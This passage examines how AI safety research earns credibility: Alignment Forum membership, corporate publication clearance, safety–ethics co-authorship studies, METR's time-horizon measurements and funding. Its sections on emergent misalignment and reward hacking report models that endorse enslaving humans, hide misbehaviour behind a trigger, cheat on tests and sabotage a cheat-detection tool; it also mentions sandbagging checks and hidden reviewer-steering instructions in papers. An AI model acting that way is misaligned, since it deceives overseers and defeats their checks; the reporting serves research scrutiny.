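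LessWrong publishes posts immediately, and readers then judge them through comments and votes. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for research on advanced AI. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate reputation scores, according to AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a version of that FAQ from about 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Non-members who submit a post get a decision within three days, and any rejection includes at least one sentence of explanation, according to AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. LessWrong publishes the post in the meantime.

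The Alignment Forum usually offers membership only after several members are excited about a person's work, and working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator wrote that the team almost never invites anyone it does not trust, or anyone without a long record of contributions it thinks are good. In another discussion, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a new member asked why they had been approved. The moderator replied that people usually get in by writing LessWrong comments that members promote, by doing alignment work that the moderator already knows and likes, or by attending an event whose participants the team wants as members.

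The forum's FAQ describes voting by readers as "peer review" and argues that a website with immediate publication suits a young field better than journals or conferences. Authors there can get faster and longer criticism than a conference referee would write. But a conference judges each paper separately, whereas forum membership goes to people who are trusted to publish whatever they write next. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, membership is closer to a fellowship than to an accepted paper. The people who granted it came from a small circle. The FAQ lists the organizations whose researchers and collaborators made up the membership, including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder.

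### Reasons for skipping conferences

*Publish or perish* condenses several conversations Krueger had with safety researchers outside universities and the large AI companies. They told him they could just talk to each other, since they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. When he said people they had not met might have useful expertise, they replied that they did not know how to write machine learning papers. He suggested that they learn or hire someone, and they answered that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger wrote the dialogue himself to make a point, so it may understate the researchers' case.

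Speed is a stronger reason. Hobbhahn compared three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. The strength of this reasoning depends on how reliable the forecast is.

Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in the subject has to talk to them. One commenter pointed out that forum posts are free to read, unlike many journal articles. Another suggested a simpler motive, that people exaggerate the drawbacks of writing papers because the work is boring and frustrating.

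The most detailed defense of not publishing came from a commenter who had worked full time on alignment for two years, partly through neuroscience, without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it. The commenter thought that for some projects, preparing conference papers would at least halve the time left for exchanging ideas with other specialists, and argued that climate modelers, too, should spend most of their time working with one another on better models. The commenter was confident that direct contact had spread the ideas to far more neuroscientists than papers would have. Authors sometimes remarked that only their collaborators and referees had ever read their papers so closely.

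A critic who wrote for both forums and journals replied that this commenter was unusually energetic, and that a young researcher without a doctorate needs a record that strangers can read. The critic also thought researchers could easily mistake their work for progress when someone else had already done it, which referees would quickly notice. And since most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The critic recommended preprints as a compromise.

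The commenter who had suggested boredom as a motive agreed with Krueger that more forum writers should make their work publishable. The commenter said the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right". So believing that advanced AI is close can be a reason to publish as well as a reason not to.

The field loses trust when its researchers skip conferences. Krueger wrote that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established academics to think that its users know very little but are very confident. Researchers in natural language processing have complained to one another that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore the usual venues and reinvent existing methods. Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and years of training earn scientists much of their public trust, and that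 safety researchers gave this up when they built their own institutions. It cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey is consistent with the argument but does not show that peer review is the reason for that confidence, and few members of the public could say which AI papers have been peer reviewed.

Conference review is also a weaker check than it used to be. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned this and has also forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot review them favorably. AI agents can also now produce a mediocre paper with hardly any human work. In response, Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* proposes, not very seriously, a journal that would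 accept only paper submissions sent by post. Raffel began looking for alternatives after trouble at ICLR, another big conference, in 2026.

Researchers who skip conferences do not miss as much useful scrutiny as they would have ten years ago. But they may lose as much standing as ever, because hiring committees and officials can keep treating conference acceptance as a mark of quality after it has become a poor one.

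### Clearance inside companies

Researchers at AI companies need permission to use any of these routes. Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and felt fairly well insulated from its commercial side, with room for research that had no obvious application. He thought this was probably harder now. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

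A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything that might look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was right. The employee said this affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never come out. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

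If these accounts are accurate, readers of OpenAI's published research see a selection that favors good news, and they cannot correct for it because they do not know what is missing. The Dutch social scientists Hessels and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with journals that reject statistically insignificant results. But anonymous recollections cannot show how often OpenAI has stopped a safety paper or changed its conclusions.

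A better documented complaint concerns OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

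OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In statements excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits*, the company called the team's work rigorous and said that it covered disruption as well as benefits. Someone at OpenAI also argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it has to take responsibility for outcomes because it releases AI as well as studying it. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it means that papers are judged on more than their accuracy.

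A dispute in October 2026 concerned what researchers may tell outsiders before publication. OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent audit. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

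OpenAI said that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or the investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied having abandoned its safety commitments.

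In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described a company that, until that week, had let staff disagree openly and encouraged them to consult independent safety groups. Their account is more favorable than the anonymous employee's account of paper clearance, though the two concern different activities. They also said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work went on, and they asked for clear ones. Without the internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone broke a rule, but employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less.

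### How separate are safety and ethics?

Since the public quarrel of 2023, two studies have tried to measure how closely safety and ethics researchers are connected, using their publications. Many people assumed after the quarrel that the two groups had little to do with each other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from one list. The two kinds were almost equally common, and only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, dropped everyone with a single paper, and mapped co-authorship among the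 remaining 4,564.

In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two people in the same group. If people in two groups of similar size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The method of labeling authors explains some of this difference. Authors are labeled by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have a co-author whose papers are all pure ethics. The 17 percent of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve people with mixed records. Such people make up 51 percent of the network, and the calculation seems to have assigned each of them to one side. When a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, their scores also move closer, which makes them more likely to be assigned to the same side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling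 the labels at random, but this does not remove the effect, because shuffled labels no longer depend on the authors' papers. The 83 percent figure probably overstates the separation.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that a few people provide most of the links between the two communities. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent lay on 88.1 percent. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 percent, so the network depends heavily on a few prolific collaborators whichever two groups are compared.

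The same comparison weakens the claim that the links are unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 percent fell to zero in both the real network and the shuffled one. Removing the 400 best-connected authors did raise the share of same-group collaborations to 90.7 percent, which suggests that they cross the divide more than others. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled, which is a noticeable but not a huge gap.

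Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by various individual researchers and 35 organizations, including Anthropic, DeepMind, MIRI and the UK AI Security Institute. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies.

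Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in their studies, and safety researchers hardly ever did. Safety researchers monitored the written reasoning of models, which no ethics paper did. But seven kinds of risk appeared in both groups of papers:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
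- unreliable benchmarks and results that nobody can reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- changes in the data a system meets after training
- malicious use

Both groups also worked on learning human values and on making systems harder to attack. They often studied the same topic for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations so that someone could be held to account when a system failed, while safety researchers wanted explanations to prevent the failure.

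The language of safety and ethics papers has become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have started to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent similarity by making all scientific prose sound the same.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguished four ways in which researchers deal with the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement and ask everyone to concentrate on technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, they attend the same meetings but keep separate agendas. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, they state their differences openly and look for problems to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote that confrontation can also be useful, because it can expose the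 boundary work by which each community decides who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. The four modes are a way of thinking about the conflict, and the paper did not measure how common each one is.

#### How selection can create a divide

Both studies needed definitions of safety and ethics to measure the distance between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count a paper on explaining a model's decisions as ethics if it was presented at FAccT, and a similar paper from a team at Anthropic as safety. FAccT exists to discuss fairness, so fairness unsurprisingly dominates the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also screened the safety papers for relevance and left out those about a single application, such as electrical grids, but took nearly everything from the two ethics conferences. They excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an effort to bring social science into safety research,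 where one would expect to find people who work on both safety and ethics.

Selecting papers by keyword avoids some of these problems but creates others. Roytburg and Miller drew their keywords from surveys of each field, so a paper counts as safety if it uses the vocabulary of safety researchers. Two groups that study the same failure under different names could therefore appear to have nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller's sample also leaves out forums, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers may be talking mainly to each other, so it could understate how separate the fields are. Nobody knows which error is larger.

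The overlaps are better evidence than the differences, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found them even though their selection of papers favored separation between the two communities. A fairer test would take papers from the same general conferences, hide their authors and origins, and ask readers from both communities to classify them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the sorting matters outside such studies because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members feel obliged to read, whom they work with, and whom officials invite as experts. They favor a broad definition of safety that includes research on bias and privacy. By that definition, a study that compares safety with ethics is comparing two parts of safety research.

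Neither study counted citations. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead because people cite papers for many reasons, and a citation does not show that they engaged with the work. But researchers who never write together may still read each other closely, so how much the two communities learn from each other remains unknown.

### Attempts to change the rules

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference for safety and ethics researchers, where a paper can, at least in principle, earn recognition from both groups. The published proceedings of the second conference, in 2026, include Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*. Roytburg and Miller noticed that even IASEAI's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They proposed joint tracks with mixed review panels, and shared tests that a model could pass only if it both resisted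 attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference. Some participants were disappointed with the event. One interviewee said it still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found the opportunities to connect superficial. Of the 93 surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area, but technical researchers reported working across disciplines less than anyone else. People who attend a joint conference are presumably more open to collaboration than their colleagues, so technical researchers who didn't attend may work across disciplines even less.

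The interviews also show how hard it can be for a junior researcher to move into another kind of research. One doctoral student had failed to interest a technical advisor in social questions, and planned to slip them into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided studies with human participants because she wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist, and feared they would think she was doing "'woman' research". A new conference will not help either of them much while their own departments decide which research counts.

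In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed rules for the research itself, whatever the route to publication. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, set out eight principles. Researchers should:

1. register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models
2. report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
3. claim no more than the evidence supports
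4. get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim
5. maintain their data and models so that others can use them
6. publish critics' reports alongside the paper
7. keep an up-to-date list of what remains uncertain
8. label speculation as speculation

A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle and gives a 2 only if the paper or its linked materials show that the authors met it. Authors may withhold dangerous or confidential details, but they must list and justify what they left out and say how someone could get access to it. A company could therefore follow the code without publishing everything, but it could no longer omit details without telling readers.

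Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only four reported tests of worst-case behavior, and all four were in areas where such tests are the subject of the research. One paper met the standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

The last result is the main evidence for the fourth principle, but the sample is small and Navaie did all the coding alone. With none out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 27.8 percent. The measure also counts only checks that a paper itself cites, so it misses replications done after publication, which is when other teams usually do them. The finding supports the claim that alignment researchers rarely arrange outside checks before publication, but it is much weaker evidence about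 whether anyone checks their work later. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and a second coder, is under way.

In a separate trial on eight papers, raters using the scoring code agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody has yet tested whether papers with high scores turn out to be right more often.

Following the code would also mean giving up the speed that drew many researchers away from conferences. A team that waits for outsiders to attack its main result will publish after rivals who do not wait, and may get less credit for the same discovery. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, since no group has much reason to go first. Conferences and funders could change that by requiring compliance for acceptance or funding, which is close to what Krueger suggested in 2023.

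## How results became funding and access, 2023 to 2026

Safety researchers who publish outside conferences lose one kind of recognition, but they can gain others. In early 2025, two groups outside the large AI companies published results that were discussed well beyond the field. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measured the length of the tasks they can complete. A team of eight, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans, found that training a language model in one bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. Both results passed through most of the credibility cycle. METR also gained access to models and data that companies keep private, a resource that is not among Latour and Woolgar's six.

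### Measuring AI in human hours

METR's cycle began with philanthropic money. The organization grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and in October 2024 it announced about $17 million from donors brought together by TED's Audacious Project. The money presumably helped pay for METR's next big project, which needed thousands of hours of skilled labor.

A benchmark, or standard test, usually measures the share of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to anything outside the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer could score. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute,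 and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run about thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

The team timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timing.

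Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to every system's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the system's time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50 percent, so the horizon is the length of task that the system is predicted to complete half the time.

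Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the expression inside σ is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the system succeeds about 23 percent of the time. On a 15-minute task, it succeeds about 77 percent of the time. An employer who wanted 80 percent reliability would have to limit the system to tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 60-minute horizon. In the real data, 80 percent horizons are similarly four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

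People often misread the measure. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

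The measure became famous for its trend. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. Over that period, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). If the trend continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of working time between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

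Progress since then has been faster. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. By May the best models were completing so many of the tasks that METR warned readers not to rely on any figure above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold under the original trend.

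The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff scored them and found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Objections to the tasks and the timings

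In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected most strongly to the human timings. METR recruited most of its engineers through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful timings per task. It paid the engineers by the hour, which gave them a reason to go slowly, and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. The engineers were also new to the work, and on a set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR accepts this last point and advises readers to treat the timings as those of a new employee or a freelancer, not an expert on the project.

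METR's defenders replied that the trend holds even if the timings are wrong. They are right if every timing is too long by the same factor, because every horizon is then too long by that factor and the doubling time does not change. Witkin answered that the errors are probably uneven. Specialists might save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one, in which case AI has improved more slowly than the graph suggests.

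In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute by allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which makes AI look more capable. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could change the doubling time. These results weaken Witkin's concern about uneven errors but do not settle it.

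Witkin also criticized the tasks. He found that eleven of the 35 task families he traced in the main part of the set had public solutions, which models might have memorized from their training data. The tasks were tidier than real work because they had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a single mistake seldom had serious consequences. When METR rated them for messiness, no model completed more than 30 percent of the messier half, and Witkin thought this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues had reported the same weakness, but found that performance was improving at a similar rate on both halves.

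The longest tasks pose a different problem, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR by then, said she did not take the specific number literally.

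METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted a more flexible curve to METR's public data and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They proposed better estimates for individual systems and did not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons.

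The most important objection to forecasting AI's effects from METR's graph comes from data about work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's figures on the tasks their staff give to AI. He calculated that, at 80 percent reliability, extrapolations of METR's graph overstate the length of these tasks 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons inferred from another capability index, not with METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion. Even if the ratios are several times too high, a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

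### A famous graph

METR gained recognition for its argument without waiting for a conference. The *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared METR's trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. By February 2026, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), it could seem as if the whole technology world was waiting for the next update to one graph. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) called the graph the most famous chart in AI and suggested that it might soon be obsolete.

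Forecasters used the graph because it gave them a number to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best one available for predicting very capable AI. In January 2026 Cotra used the trend to predict that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she wrote that this already felt much too conservative. Campaigners used the graph too. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the push to slow AI development. Supporters of that push included Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

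Other researchers also began to use METR's public data to ask their own questions, much as diabetes researchers had used somatostatin. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50 percent horizon, and its 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR found a wider gap between the two horizons, so a constant failure rate is at best an approximation.

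METR estimated how the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete with 50 percent reliability was changing over time. Coast FM reported that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. Within a year, the press had dropped METR's qualifications without enough evidence to justify doing so, while METR was still publishing lists of common misunderstandings.

### The programmer trial

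In a trial METR published on July 10, 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

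The trial and the time horizon conflict less than they seem to, because the trial's programmers knew their projects, whereas the time horizon's hours were based on how long newcomers took. METR had already found that its own maintainers solved problems many times faster than contractors. An AI system could therefore match a contractor and still slow down a programmer who knows the project well.

METR's home page lists ten items of press coverage from July 10 to July 21, 2025, and two from the second half of March, after the time horizon appeared. The dates suggest that the trial drew more attention at first than the time horizon had. Skeptics also had a good reason to believe the trial's finding that AI was less useful than its users thought, because many people at METR worry about rapid progress in AI and the finding did not help their case. This may have made skeptics readier to trust METR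 on other subjects, but that is an inference. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against basing policy on extinction forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests in the November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, but he was not commenting on the trial.

The slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR began a larger study with around 40 programmers, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter concluded that newer models probably do speed programmers up, though METR could not measure by how much. The programmers who dropped out or held back tasks expected AI to help a great deal, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods.

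### What METR gained

After METR gained recognition, it hired new staff, asked for more money, and got deeper access to companies. It hired Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI worried that its research was becoming advocacy, and Cotra, who had spent years forecasting AI progress for the field's largest funder. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main programs in 2026. By February 2026 it was hiring heavily, which suggests money was coming in. The graph and the trial very likely helped, but this is an inference from the order of events.

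Christiano's center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, so the time horizon cannot explain why companies first gave METR access. They have since given it much more access. In August 2025 METR assessed GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its own results were not misleading.

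Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable without publishing information that competitors or criminals could use. It did not present the arrangement as a reward for any particular result. Still, a company that wants the public to believe an outside assessment needs an assessor people already trust, and by 2026 METR was the best known.

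### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reached a wide audience with far fewer resources. In *Emergent Misalignment*, posted in February 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example showed a user asking for help with a program and an assistant supplying code with a security hole that it did not mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

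On eight questions chosen to show the effect, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and suggestions of dangerous activities for a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, a better estimate of how common the behavior was.

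In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the code had the same flaws, the misalignment apparently depended on the implied intention to harm the user. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It then behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

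Before publishing, the team asked other researchers what they expected, and few predicted the result. Others soon reproduced it. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, working through a training program called MATS, produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI reproduced it the same month, including in models trained by reinforcement learning. Its researchers found a pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with morally dubious characters in text and strongly influenced the behavior. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage.

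A November 2025 Anthropic study used a setup closer to ordinary training. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tests where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to help build a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misalignment.

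These replications are strong evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic sell language models and had reason to hope the effect would not replicate. The companies' interest in the effect also fits Latour and Woolgar's view that scientists take up results they can use. A company that trains models on millions of tasks needs to know whether a few bad tasks can make a model behave badly in general.

The team also won formal recognition. ICML accepted the paper in 2025, and in January 2026 *Nature* published a version that reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some newer models. A physicist or an official who had never heard of the Alignment Forum would know *Nature*. The work had gone from data to argument, publication and recognition in eleven months. The remaining step, from recognition to money, is an inference. A paper in *Nature* normally makes it easier to raise funds and recruit,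 but only grant records that mention the work could show that this one did.

### Grants and training programs

Since the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving and spent much more. Between January 2024 and late 2025 it gave over $205 million to recipients including nonprofits, universities and individuals for work on what it calls navigating transformative AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient. That is about ten times what the Future Fund spent on AI in the first half of 2022. In one call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research.

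Governments spent less, but computer science departments know how to weigh a grant from a national science agency, whereas a large gift from a donor who fears extinction may mean little to a hiring committee. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation began a $20 million program on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research. Even so, the publication Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organizations still turn to donors motivated by extinction risk.

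Funders also pay to train new researchers. MATS matches people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in became nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. In the hormone laboratory, a doctorate separated people who could invest in a research program from those who worked for wages. A place at MATS now partly serves that function in AI safety, and the program takes months instead of years. The funders of MATS and similar programs, such as ARENA, are a close-knit group that also funds many of the organizations that hire the graduates.

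With so few funders, their preferences could decide what people study. Dan Hendrycks has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics in natural language processing had joined in because students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." The citation data described earlier complicate Hendrycks's explanation, because interpretability attracts far more attention than its grants would predict. Researchers may simply have found the subject interesting or cheap to work on. In late 2025, Google DeepMind was reported to be pulling back from some of its interpretability work, although it could afford to continue.

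### Access as a seventh resource

A researcher with money can hire staff and buy computers, but cannot buy permission to study an unreleased model or a company's internal records. This access works much like the six resources in Latour and Woolgar's model of the credibility cycle and could reasonably count as a seventh, though no sociologist appears to have added it. METR's history suggests that recognition helps researchers gain access. They can then use it to collect data that nobody else has, and turn the data into arguments and publications.

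A grant from one donor can fund research on any company, but access granted by a company only allows research on that company, so the supplier of the resource is also the subject of the research. The firms that sold radiation counters to the hormone laboratory presumably had no stake in which hormones it discovered, but an AI company has a great deal at stake in what an evaluator finds.

Researchers without access to the most advanced models may choose other problems or change employers. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study these models, and that work done without them can feel less relevant. The belief is partly mistaken, since some employees of AI companies report having little more access than academics. But it can still draw people toward the companies and toward questions that are easy to study with the companies' models.

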